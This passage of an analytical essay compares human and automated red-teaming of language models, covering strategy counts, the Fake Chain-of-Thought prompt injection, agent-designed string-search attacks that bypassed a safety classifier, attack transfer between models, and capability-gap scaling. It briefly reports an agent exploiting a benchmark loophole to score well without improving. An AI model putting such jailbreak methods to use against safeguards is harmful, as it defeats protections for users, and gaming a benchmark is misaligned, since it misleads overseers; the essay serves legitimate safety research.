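The comparison also depends on how many people and sessions contributed to the samples, which 智东西 doesn't report. If a strategy appears in 1% of Anvil's sessions, a random sample of 100 sessions will miss it 37% of the time. Anvil may therefore have used some of the 18 strategies credited only to people, in sessions that weren't sampled, and people may likewise have used some of the six credited only to Anvil. If the human sample was much larger, people could have shown more variety for that reason alone. Ecologists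 handle this problem by comparing samples of equal size. Anthropic could do the same by repeatedly drawing equal numbers of records at random and averaging the number of strategies found in each draw.

Datasets with the same number of records can still differ in how many people contributed, and a hundred records from one bounty hunter will usually contain fewer strategies than one record each from a hundred hunters. Adding more people should uncover new strategies for longer than adding more sessions of the same model, but at some point new recruits must mostly repeat what others have tried. Nobody has published a curve showing how the number of strategies found grows as people or sessions are added. It would be more useful than the single count of 54, because a developer could use it to judge whether the next bounty or the next thousand sessions would be likely to find anything new.

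All of these figures depend on how Claude grouped the records into strategies. If it had merged similar strategies, humans and Anvil would have shared more of them, and the estimate of unseen strategies would probably have fallen. If it had made finer distinctions, many shared strategies would have split into a human version and an Anvil version. Human readers could check the grouping by sorting the same records without knowing whether a human or Anvil produced each one.

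### What counts as new

A strategy can be new to the attacker, new to the literature or new in kind. If Anvil independently finds a trick that red-teamers have used for years, the trick is new to Anvil. It is also new to the literature if nobody has described it publicly. A strategy is new in kind if it exploits a weakness that no known strategy exploits, so that defences against known strategies don't protect against it.

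People often call an attack "novel" when it only combines known strategies. *MAD-MAX* (2025) describes a program that sorts known strategies into clusters, picks the clusters most relevant to a goal and combines strategies from them. The paper calls the results "diverse novel attacks". The combinations may well be new to the literature, and a defender may have no defense against them. But a program that only combines known strategies can't find a weakness unrelated to any of them.

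Researchers often cannot tell whether a language model invented a strategy or remembered it. The models that generate these attacks learned from internet text that includes papers and forum posts about jailbreaks. Human red-teamers read the same papers, but they can usually say where an idea came from, while a model's account of its sources is much less reliable.

### Fake Chain-of-Thought

OpenAI makes the best-known claim that a program discovered a new kind of attack. It credits an early version of GPT-Red with a "novel class" of prompt injections called Fake Chain-of-Thought. The planted text imitates the target's chain of thought (its working notes), and the target may treat the attacker's claims as conclusions it has already reached. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained against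 GPT-Red's attacks.

People had described closely related attacks by 2025. *SAGE-COT*, submitted anonymously in September 2025 to the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, presents a jailbreak that uses generated chains of thought. It says that other recent methods already exploit models' reasoning to obtain harmful answers. OpenAI says it trained the precursors of GPT-Red over the six months before July 2026, so the published jailbreaks probably came first.

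Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago describe an even more similar attack. They attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by placing requests inside text that imitated a compliant chain of thought. They found the model impressively robust in general but exploitable through its reasoning.

These precedents were jailbreaks, whereas OpenAI classes GPT-Red's attacks as prompt injections. Using fake reasoning in a prompt injection may have been new to the literature, though in its announcement OpenAI doesn't discuss earlier work or explain how it checked whether the technique was new. Presenting an attacker's words as the model's own thoughts wasn't a new idea. The class of attack doesn't look fundamentally new either, since attackers had long disguised planted text as a message from the user or the developer, and imitating the model's own notes extends the disguise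 to another trusted source.

GPT-Red may still have reached the idea independently, since self-play rewarded results and didn't require it to copy a published method. But OpenAI hasn't said whether the training data for the model it started from included descriptions of such jailbreaks.

The discovery was valuable to OpenAI even if the strategy was not new. Researchers had written about fake reasoning before OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, yet GPT-5.1 still failed against GPT-Red's version almost every time. GPT-Red supplied a working attack on OpenAI's own product and enough examples to train against it, which OpenAI could not get just from knowing that the strategy existed. For a developer, whether an attack gets past its current defences can matter more than whether researchers have already described it.

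A single new class of attack is also weak evidence of how often programs discover new classes. OpenAI presents it as one example of its progress and doesn't say how many others GPT-Red has found, or how many human red-teamers found in the same period.

### What Claudini added to known methods

*Claudini* (2026) is a better test of invention because its researchers recorded every step. They asked AI agents to write better algorithms for string search, which alters an attack's text step by step. The agents started with more than 30 published methods and their results. They wrote a new method, tested it, studied the score and tried again, about 100 times per run. These methods need access to the target's internal calculations, so they work only on models whose weights the attacker has.

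The agents' methods beat all the existing ones. One target was an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 questions about weapons of mass destruction that the agents hadn't seen, the best published method got past the classifier 48% of the time, while the best methods from two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 did so 75% and 80% of the time. The second target was a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The best published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82% of the 50 test cases. The best agent-written methods succeeded on all of them, even though the agents had developed those methods on other models and for a different task.

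*Claudini* calls these algorithms novel in its abstract, but its discussion says that the researchers "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty". Both descriptions can be fair, because nobody had published these particular algorithms, but most of the progress came from combining parts of known methods and adjusting their settings. The few ideas that the researchers consider genuinely new were mostly ways of restarting a search that had stopped improving.

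To test how much the library mattered, the researchers repeated the run with only one published method to start from. They measured loss, which falls towards zero as the target becomes certain to produce the text the attacker wants. The table compares the best methods on the same small model.

| Source of the method | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 with the library | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 with the library | 1.06 |
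| Best published method, automatically tuned | 1.70 |
| Opus 4.6 with one published method | 2.12 |
| Best published method, untuned | 3.78 |
| GPT-5.5 with one published method | 6.03 |

With the library, both agents beat even a tuned version of the best method people had published. Without the library, Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the tuned version, and GPT-5.5 did worse than the untuned one. The agents' lead therefore depended on ideas people had accumulated over several years.

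If anything, the experiment understates this dependence, because the agents could still use the internet. Opus 4.6 found another published method online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the settings of the method it had. But the results come from very few runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The comparison also didn't include human researchers with the same library and budget. A person who spent weeks combining 30 published methods might also have beaten each of them.

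GPT-5.5 did have one original idea. Within eight attempts, it noticed a loophole in the benchmark that let it score well without improving the attack. The researchers excluded the result from their main comparison and told it not to pursue the idea. When they tried the method on Meta's defended model, it did worse than the best tuned method that people had published. OpenAI had complained in 2024 about this kind of result, a new approach that doesn't work as an attack.

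The evidence on diversity from these runs is also mixed. Two runs of Opus 4.6 against the safety classifier produced very different algorithms. But in the other experiment, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, independently came up with the same central idea. A developer that adds a second company's model to its automated red team may therefore gain less variety than it expects, at least when both models start from the same library and optimize for the same score.

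The researchers suspect that their set-up limited the agents. An agent had to run a complete attack to learn anything, whereas a human researcher can test part of an idea, examine why it failed and follow up odd results. They regard the result as a lower bound on what such agents can do. That seems right, particularly as developers have since released stronger models. A good follow-up would give newer agents the single starting method, no internet access and freedom to run small experiments. If those agents matched the ones that had the library, it would be much harder to argue that programs need people to supply the ideas.

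## Whether attacks carry over to other models

Most of the comparisons so far scored each attack only on the model it was made for, so people could still be better at making attacks that carry over to other models, even where programs succeed more often. Attacks that carry over are more dangerous, and more useful to anyone testing several models.

### How a transfer test works

To test whether attacks transfer, researchers collect attacks on one model (the source), send them unchanged to another (the target) and count how many succeed. They compare this with a baseline, which is how often the target gives the forbidden answer when someone simply asks. Suppose customers find wordings that make one bookshop's assistant reveal how a novel ends, then try them on a rival shop's assistant. If the rival's assistant reveals the ending to 20% of people who ask outright, and 25% of the copied attacks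 work, very little has transferred.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a machine-generated jailbreak for Llama 3 70B that also worked on OPT-125m, a model less than 1/500 the size. But OPT-125m never had safety training, so it might have complied without any jailbreak.

Another common measure is the transfer ratio, which *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. An attack that works 40% of the time on the source and 20% on the target has a ratio of 0.5. High ratios can be misleading. The highest ratio among the 13 attacks tested was 2.62, for an attack that succeeded on the targets only 11% of the time. It had worked 2.5% of the time on one of the sources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a few successes on the targets were enough to produce a large ratio.

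How well an attack carries over also depends on what the attacker reuses. An exact text is the easiest to reuse, because an attacker can perfect it unmonitored on an open model and then send it to a closed model once. A strategy has to be reworded for each model, which takes more attempts, but it can survive changes that defeat a particular wording. An attacking program can also carry over, if it finds new attacks on a model it has not been used on before.

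Testers care whether attacks carry over to other models because they reuse them. Gray Swan says the attacks it tests models with come from its contests, which only makes sense if attacks on old models are informative about new ones. A developer fixing a single model has less reason to care, since an attack that works only on that model is still a weakness in it.

### Optimised strings

The best-known early claim about transfer comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023), which introduced a string-search algorithm called GCG. GCG adds a nonsensical ending to a forbidden request and alters that ending until the model complies. Zou and colleagues claimed that one such ending could work on many requests, and on models GCG had not been run on.

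Later results were much less consistent. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes transfer as unpredictable and sometimes hard to achieve, especially to models with heavy safety training. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) still calls transfer well established, but its data show that transfer is uneven. The team generated 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small open models. Some strings worked on many requests, while others failed on the request they were made for and worked on different ones.

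The strings do badly against closed models. Hu and colleagues list success rates for GCG of 12.5% on GPT-4o and 3% on Claude 3.5. GCG needs a model's internal gradients, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide, so these strings were almost certainly found using other models. GCG reached 44% on Llama 3 8B, where it could use the gradients. The algorithms in *Claudini* did carry over to a new model, but they searched for new strings there.

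### Attacks from the contests

After the 2026 prompt injection contest, the organisers tested how well the winning attacks transferred. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that they replayed 2,679 winning entries unchanged on 15 models, using at most nine entries for each combination of model and scenario. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally succeeded against.

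| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% when rerun | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Attacks that beat robust models seem to transfer much better than attacks that beat weak ones. Part of this difference could arise because attacks on robust models are mostly retried on weaker models, which are easier to break anyway. For example, Ball and colleagues found that strings from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than the reverse, but Qwen was also easier to break with its own strings. The contest data allow a fairer comparison because they include different attacks on the same target, so the target's weakness can't explain the gap. On Claude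 Sonnet 4.5, attacks that had beaten Opus worked at least 44% of the time, compared with 1% for attacks that had beaten Qwen.

Differences in the scenarios may explain some of this, though. Entrants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and these were probably among the easiest in which to break any model. The attacks on Qwen came from a wider range of scenarios. A fairer test would use only scenarios in which entrants had broken both models. Entrants also moved between models and reused attacks that worked, so some of the 44 attacks may have broken weaker models before anyone tried them on Opus.

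Many winning attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally worked on. For Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The attacks on Opus therefore succeeded about as often on some other models as a winning attack typically does when rerun on its original model.

Human attacks transferred much less well to Opus. Of all 2,679 attacks, about 67 (2.5%) worked on it, counting any successful reruns of the 44 that had already beaten Opus. If at least half of those 44 worked again, fewer than 2% of the attacks from other models worked on Opus. Entrants' ordinary attempts on Opus succeeded 0.5% of the time, so attacks that had beaten other models were perhaps three times as likely to work as an average attempt, but they still nearly always failed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% of the attacks worked, compared with 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't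 in the contest.

The 2025 agent contest showed much the same pattern. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attacks on two of the more robust models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried over best to other models. The winning attacks also broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which entrants had never attacked. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One reusable template broke three Gemini models on 45% to 58% of behaviours, but models from Cohere and Meta on 33%. Most attacks were more specialised than this template.

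Whole conversations can transfer too, as Marx and Dunaiski found when they replayed Li and colleagues' conversations on commercial models.

A strategy can carry over even when its wording doesn't. Fake Chain-of-Thought, which imitates a model's own reasoning, had the highest success rate per attempt of any strategy in the 2026 contest. In the replays, it succeeded 27% of the time, slightly behind three other strategies at around 30%. The organisers suspect that models expect reasoning in different formats. If so, the same idea might work if an attacker adapted the format to each model. Entrants had already tried the strategy in nearly 14,000 prompt injection submissions before OpenAI credited GPT-Red with discovering it.

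### Attacks that models write

In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 design attacking programs, keep the best and improve on them for up to ten generations, using only small open models as targets. They then ran the programs on larger models without further tuning. The table shows how the program developed against Llama 2 7B did on HarmBench requests not used to develop it.

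| Target | Requests broken | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 46 |
| Qwen3 Max | 96% | 167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 221 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 957 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 736 |

Yuan and colleagues describe this as strong transfer, but only the program was carried over between models. It wrote new attacks for each model, improved them using the model's replies and a judge's scores, and could stop as soon as one succeeded. This is useful to testers, who can run the same program on new models, but it doesn't show that an attack text prepared on Llama 2 would work on GPT-5.1 in a single try.

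The 100% figures may also be slightly too high. Five people checked 200 of the programs' results and decided by majority that about 13 of the 151 recorded successes, or 9%, weren't real. A program that keeps trying until a judge accepts an answer will sometimes stop because the judge made a mistake.

A second program, developed against Qwen3 8B, succeeded on only 70% of requests against GPT-5.1 and 44% against GPT-5.2. Llama 2 had been harder to break than Qwen3 8B during development, so this is consistent with the contest finding that attacks on robust models carry over best. But the second program also used a different attacker model and made far fewer queries per success, and either difference could explain its lower success rates.

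Xu and colleagues tested whether prompts generated against one model also work on others. They used 13 attacks to generate prompts against four source models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then sent those prompts to three open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. In a separate test, they ran each attack afresh on ten models. The table shows the five attacks most relevant to comparing people with programs.

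| Attack | What drives it | Run afresh on ten models | Replayed on three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | search guided by word probabilities | 58% | 43% |
| PAP | persuasion techniques chosen by people | 49% | 36% |
| ReNeLLM | disguised tasks designed by people | 67% | 32% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | a model that builds a library of strategies | 40% | 30% |
| PAIR | a model that rewrites after each refusal | 50% | 28% |

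The best of the five attacks had an average success rate of only 43% when its prompts were replayed on three fairly small models. All five did better when they could write new prompts for each model, even though the ten models in that test included some of the most robust of the time. This fits the AgenticRed results, in which a program that could adapt did well on models it had never seen.

The two attacks built on human strategies transferred slightly better than the two that rely more on model-generated ideas. But other attacks based on human ideas did far worse, including one that writes requests in cipher, which transferred 3.7% of the time. Programs also produced the prompts for all of these attacks, so the experiment gives little reason to think that human strategies transfer better in general. Its rates can't be compared with the contest's, because Xu and colleagues included prompts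 that had failed on the source model, while the contest's organisers replayed only prompts that had succeeded.

Model-written attacks can carry over from a small model to a large one. Hu and colleagues' program, Jailbreak-Zero, tests its attacks on a small open model such as Llama 3 8B and keeps only those that draw a harmful answer five times out of five. The researchers report that most of these also work on the intended target. The program's very high success rates on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggest that this screening works well, but those rates count successful requests rather than successful attacks, and the program may have had many attacks to try for each request.

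Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, has made a similar point. *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, CyberScoop's summary of a podcast from September 2026, describes him discussing jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but it gives no models or dates. He co-wrote both the 2023 paper on GCG and the paper on Jailbreak-Zero and may have had one of them in mind, so his remark isn't clearly independent evidence. Such transfer is also far from reliable, since none of the winning attacks on Qwen3 VL in Gray Swan's own contest worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

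### Why attacks transfer

The same attack may mislead different models because they represent text in similar ways internally. Angell and colleagues tested this explanation on every pairing of 20 open models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each. They measured how similar two models were by checking how often both placed the same prompts close together in their internal representations, using 10,000 harmless prompts.

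The more alike two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity is not the only factor.

The researchers then deliberately made models more alike. In one of three experiments, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B to imitate Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The models' representations became more similar, and attacks on Qwen worked better on Llama. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves, though the training may have changed other things about Qwen. The result is also worrying for developers of closed models, since an attacker could train an imitator without asking a forbidden question.

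Ball and colleagues studied what a successful string does inside a model. They subtracted a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The result, v, is a direction associated with refusal. If a is the activity for a request alone and a′ is the activity once the string is added, the string's push away from refusal is

a · v − a′ · v.

Strings with a larger push were more likely to transfer. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. The models tested had at most 13 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold in the largest models.

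Shared training data may also help attacks transfer. Models from one developer learn from overlapping data, which would explain why they share weaknesses, but they usually have similar safety training too, which could also explain it. Xu and colleagues attribute transfer partly to habits that all language models learn from text, such as continuing an answer in the way it began. They inferred this from which attacks transferred, without varying the training data. The imitation experiment did vary the data, so it supports this explanation as well as the one about representations. Both could be true, since similar data could make the representations similar.

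A third possible explanation is that some attacks use ordinary persuasion, and any model trained to be helpful is vulnerable to it. PAP kept most of its effectiveness on new models, with an average transfer ratio of 0.90. Offering rewards or threatening punishment was also among the three most successful strategies in the 2026 contest. Neither result separates the effect of persuasion from that of the rest of the attack, and persuasion can't explain why nonsensical strings sometimes transfer.

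These explanations don't clearly favour people or programs. Language models can write persuasively, and a person can stumble on a quirk of one model just as a program can. How an attacker is trained may matter more. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers trained by reinforcement learning on weak models did poorly against robust ones. GPT-Red trained against many defenders that kept improving, which should reduce the problem, but all of them were OpenAI models.

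### A fair test of people against programs

None of these studies compares how well human and machine attacks transfer under matched conditions. The contests replayed only human attacks, Xu and colleagues replayed only machine-generated prompts, and AgenticRed could adapt to each target, which a replayed prompt can't do.

In a fair test, people and several programs would attack the same source models in the same scenarios, with equal budgets and feedback. Researchers would take equal numbers of successful attacks from each side in every scenario, and limit how many could come from one person or one run of a program. They would rerun each attack several times on its source model, because otherwise the side with more reliable attacks could appear to have more transferable ones. Then they would replay the attacks on models from other developers, with the same judge and a baseline for each target.

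The researchers could test strategies separately from wording by describing the human and machine strategies to a single model and having it write new attacks for each target within a fixed number of tries. Differences in how well people and programs word their attacks would then matter much less.

The test would need about 390 independent attacks from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between transfer rates of 40% and 50%. It would need more if many of the attacks were variations on one template. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 would be far too few.

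OpenAI and Gray Swan could run an easier version with material they already have. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's copy of the 2026 contest, and the contest's organisers have already taken the human attacks that beat GPT-5.1 and replayed them on the other models. If they did the same with GPT-Red's successful attacks, they could compare how well human and machine attacks carry over in each scenario. GPT-Red's greater experience with OpenAI's models would still complicate the result, but much less than it complicated the comparison on GPT-5.1.

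## How attack success scales with capability, and what that predicts

GPT-Red and Anvil beat particular groups of people at attacking models that were current in 2026. Attackers and targets are both improving, so a forecast needs an estimate of how attack success depends on the ability of each. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having language models of very different abilities attack one another.

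The attackers were 22 open models. Models with safety training often refuse to write attacks, which would have made some capable models look like poor attackers. The researchers therefore retrained each model on close to 1,500 harmful examples to stop it refusing. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects such as engineering, law and psychology. The retraining changed no model's score by more than four percentage points.

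The targets were open models with their safety training intact and closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of more than 600 attacker-target pairs, the attacker used up to four published methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with about 25 attempts per request. A request counted as broken if any attempt worked, and the researchers kept the result of the most successful method. The success rates are therefore the share of requests broken within a fairly small number of attempts.

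An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. The best result any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and steeply after that. In a side experiment, changing the model that graded attempts during the attack made almost no difference to success over 25 attempts, so stronger attackers seem to succeed by writing better attacks rather than by choosing better among them.

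### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap with log-odds. If the attacker's exam score is a and the target's is t, the gap is

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

The gap is zero when the attacker and target are equally capable and negative when the target is more capable. Log-odds give more weight to gains near the top of the scale. A rise in score from 0.20 to 0.30 counts as 0.54, while one from 0.89 to 0.99 counts as 2.5, which fits the intuition that the last few questions are the hardest to get right.

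For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line between the gap and the log-odds of success, s:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = kδ + b.

Here k sets how fast success changes with the gap, and b sets how often an attacker succeeds against a target of equal ability. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when success is plotted as an ordinary percentage. Panfilov and colleagues base their forecast on what they describe as the median trend across targets, with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

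The paper models a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed score of 0.898. If the target scores 0.95, the log-odds are 2.18 for the person and 2.94 for the target, a gap of about −0.77. The predicted log-odds of a successful attack are then 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12, or a success rate of 11%. An attacking model as capable as the target would succeed on 31% of the requests, because its gap would be zero.

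The paper's main inference from that difference is that people will succeed less and less often if their ability stays fixed while targets improve. Model attackers can improve along with the targets, so they need not fall behind. The same reasoning applies to systems that companies have already released, since each stronger open model increases the attacker's advantage over them.

### How much the forecast depends on the line

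The separate fits for individual targets give a much less dramatic forecast. Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of their median because the line fitted them badly. Of the 23 other targets with published fits, 19 have a positive b, so an equally able attacker would succeed on more than half the requests. Across all 23, the median k is about 1.45 and the median b is about 1.23. With these values, the person would succeed on 77% of requests against an equally able target and 53% against one that scores 0.95.

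The individual fits appear to use the better of two attack methods, while the forecast uses the best of four. This mismatch can't explain the difference, because choosing from fewer methods should lower success rates. The table shows how much the choice of line matters, with o3 as the second example because it was the most capable target in the study.

| Target's exam score | Person's success, line used in the forecast | Person's success, line fitted to o3 |
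|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 82% |
| 0.898 (equal to the person) | 31% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 49% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 15% |

Success falls on both lines. A human attacker's success rate drops to 10% when the target scores 0.95 on one line and 0.994 on the other. Models may never reach 0.994, because large exams usually contain some questions with faulty answers. The upper end of the o3 line is an extrapolation, since every attacker that faced o3 was much weaker than it.

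The trend is more reliable than any particular percentage. One method, TAP, which develops several versions of an attack at once and keeps the best, produced a higher and steeper curve than the others. Every attacker did better on a different set of 50 requests, about catastrophic harms, but stronger attackers still did better than weaker ones. The study supports a claim about the direction of the trend, but developers can't use it to predict the year in which their human testers will stop finding anything.

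### Whether people fit the curve

The study included no human attackers. Its human score of 0.898 is an assumption, and a generous one for any individual, since few people could answer 90% of hard questions on chemistry, law and philosophy. It is closer to the score of a panel of specialists. The score may also measure the wrong ability. The attacking models' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering, and the researchers suspect that persuasiveness is part of the reason. A very persuasive person could therefore be a far better attacker than her physics score would predict. The Australian lawyer who led the original Arena may be an example.

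People also learn from one attack to the next. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a person who finds an exploit will reuse it on the next request, whereas the attack methods in their study start afresh each time. Over months, experience could make a red-teamer more effective without changing her exam score. The evidence from 2026 suggests that this learning hasn't kept pace. Anthropic's contractors and bounty hunters found less as its safeguards improved, and Gray Swan's chief executive says fewer people can attack current agents. But pay and stronger defences could account for much of that decline, so it only weakly supports the capability gap as the cause.

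Tools are a more serious problem for the assumption that a red-teamer's ability is fixed. The experts who attacked Anthropic's models sent requests by script and used helper models to write code. A red-teamer who can use the newest unguarded model is at least as able as that model, because she can always let it do the work, so her combined ability rises with every release. This keeps her success rate up but does not necessarily protect her job, since the developer could run the same model without her. Her value depends on how much she adds to the model, which an exam score for a person working alone does not measure.

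Programs don't fit the curve perfectly either. Panfilov and colleagues warn that training could make a weak model a much stronger attacker than you'd expect from its exam score. In 2025 they thought this was a limited concern, because such attackers often did badly against newer targets. GPT-Red's self-play training has made the concern larger, and the curve would probably underestimate GPT-Red's success as an attacker.

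Attack success also depends on the target's defences. When attacker and target are equally capable, the fitted success rate is under 2% against Llama 2 7B and 95% against Qwen 2.5 32B. The Llama figure is rough because the fit was poor, but the models clearly differ in something besides capability. The researchers suggest that Llama 2's training made it refuse too readily, even for some harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B was trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models were more capable but easier to break. In the 2026 prompt injection contest, human attackers likewise succeeded over six times as often per attempt against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

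A developer can also make a model harder to attack without changing its ability. 智东西 reports that successive versions of the classifier that protects hidden reasoning at least tripled the number of requests Anvil needed to break half its sessions, from 2,631 to 9,003 on Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1. Human red-teaming could therefore become unproductive sooner than the capability gap implies against developers that invest in defences, but remain productive for years against those that don't.

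### What a stronger base model does for the attacker

Results from Anvil, Anthropic's attacker, give some support to the curve outside the laboratory conditions of 2025. Anvil usually succeeded more often when Anthropic built it on a more capable Claude model. The attacker therefore tends to improve when Anthropic trains a better model, even if nobody works on the attacker itself. By contrast, a bounty programme gains from a new model only if its participants get to use it.

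Safeguards on the attacking model can cancel this advantage. When Anthropic left them on, they blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, most of them at the first request. An outsider who copied Anvil's design and ran it on an ordinary Claude account would therefore achieve very little. She would need a model without these safeguards, usually an open one.

If the best closed model scores 0.90 and the best open model 0.85, the published line implies that the developer can attack its model with an equally able attacker and break 31% of requests, while the outsider breaks 17%. A developer with a real lead over open models can thus find weaknesses before most criminals do. But removing an open model's safeguards is cheap, as the retraining in the 2025 study showed, and some criminals will steal access to a better model or break a guarded one by hand and then use it as an attacker. Anthropic also tested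 only its own safeguards on its own attacker, so a rival's model with looser rules might comply with more requests.

### Why a comparative advantage may not be enough

If programs improve with each model and people don't, programs may eventually be better at every part of red-teaming. Economists would point out that people could still have a comparative advantage. They would be right, but a comparative advantage would protect people's role in red-teaming less than it seems to.

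Suppose that $1,000 buys either of the following amounts of work. The numbers are invented.

| | Flaws of a known type | Flaws of a new type | Known-type flaws given up for each new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The machine is better at finding both known and new types of flaws. But it gives up ten known-type flaws for every new-type flaw it finds, while the person gives up only two, so the person has the comparative advantage in finding new types.

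This matters if machine time is scarce. Suppose a developer has $10,000 worth of human time and $10,000 worth of machine time, and can't get more of either. If the person looks for known types of flaw and the machine divides its time equally between known and new types, together they find 110 flaws of known types and 10 of new types. If the person looks only for new types, she finds five. The machine can find another five for $2,500 and use the remaining $7,500 to find 150 flaws of known types. Having the person specialise therefore gives the developer the same 10 flaws of new types and 40 more of known types.

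Now suppose the developer can buy as much machine time as it likes. The person finds five new flaws for $10,000 and the machine would find 20 for the same money, so the developer would do better to spend it on the machine. The person keeps her comparative advantage, but to compete on price she would have to do the same work for a quarter of the pay. Red-teaming needs little computing power compared with training a model, so this second case is probably closer to the truth for a large developer.

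The example treats all new flaws as equally valuable, but the person's remaining value lies in any flaws she finds that the machine would miss at any budget. Anvil missed 18 of the 48 strategies that people used on Anthropic's biology classifiers. If the same proportion of her new flaws were out of the machine's reach, $1,000 would buy about 0.19 such flaws, or about $5,300 each. If the proportion were one in ten, each would cost $20,000. A developer that fears a catastrophe might pay either price, but the bookshop would not.

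The human red-teamer could also become worth hiring again if the machine starts finding fewer new flaws. A second run of the same program often finds the same flaws as the first. Once an extra $1,000 of machine time yields fewer than 0.5 new flaws, down from two, she is the better buy, even if the machine could eventually have found everything she does.

### The case for each side

Anthropic set out the developers' view before it had a system to prove it. In its roadmap, the company argues that its safeguards may one day have to withstand attackers more sophisticated than a bounty can simulate, including states with large teams dedicated to breaking them. A few hundred part-time participants can't imitate such a team, however good the best of them are. A program can work around the clock before a release, apply everything it finds to the next model and grow with the budget.

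The same document describes it as plausible that, as soon as early 2027, Anthropic's systems could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy and AI. If that happens, red-teaming would probably not be an exception, because attempts take few resources, results arrive within seconds, and a judge can score them. AI systems have tended to improve fastest under those conditions. Anthropic is predicting the success of its own products, but the argument about conditions doesn't depend on trusting that prediction.

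One argument that people will remain essential comes from the history of the field. Panfilov and colleagues forecast a decline in human red-teaming, but they credit people with several strategies that didn't emerge naturally from automated pipelines, including attacks spread over several turns and attacks that divide a request into pieces. These strategies also transferred well to other models. Anvil relied heavily on dividing tasks into pieces in its cybersecurity tests, so a program can clearly use such a strategy once it exists. It is much less clear that a program would have found it without decades of human writing to learn from.

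Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) argues that when one operator can run hundreds of attacks in an afternoon, the valuable skill becomes triage, which means deciding which successful attacks are real risks for a particular product. Reviewing 400 findings at 15 minutes each would take a specialist 100 hours. Automated attacks can therefore increase demand for human judgement even as they reduce demand for human attackers. The added demand for judgement will last only while models are worse than specialists at triage.

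The best argument that humans will keep an edge is that they can notice harms nobody thought to list. Suppose the bookshop's assistant never reveals an ending but guesses from a customer's orders that she is seriously ill, and offers sympathy. An automated attacker rewarded for extracting endings would score nothing for that conversation and try something else. A person reading it would probably stop and report it. The developer could then add a rule and train the attacker to look for violations, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

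The two sides disagree mostly about how much of red-teaming a judge can score. Developers have a strong case where the forbidden result is known in advance, as do their opponents where the system's owner hasn't decided what it wants. A judge can only partly score new strategies, because it can reward attacks for being different but can't reliably recognise a new idea.

### The record so far

On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building a method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the collective ability of all its bounty participants by 1 January 2027. It said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, because it had a technical path in mind but progress on a research problem is hard to predict. It met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after Anvil had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons.

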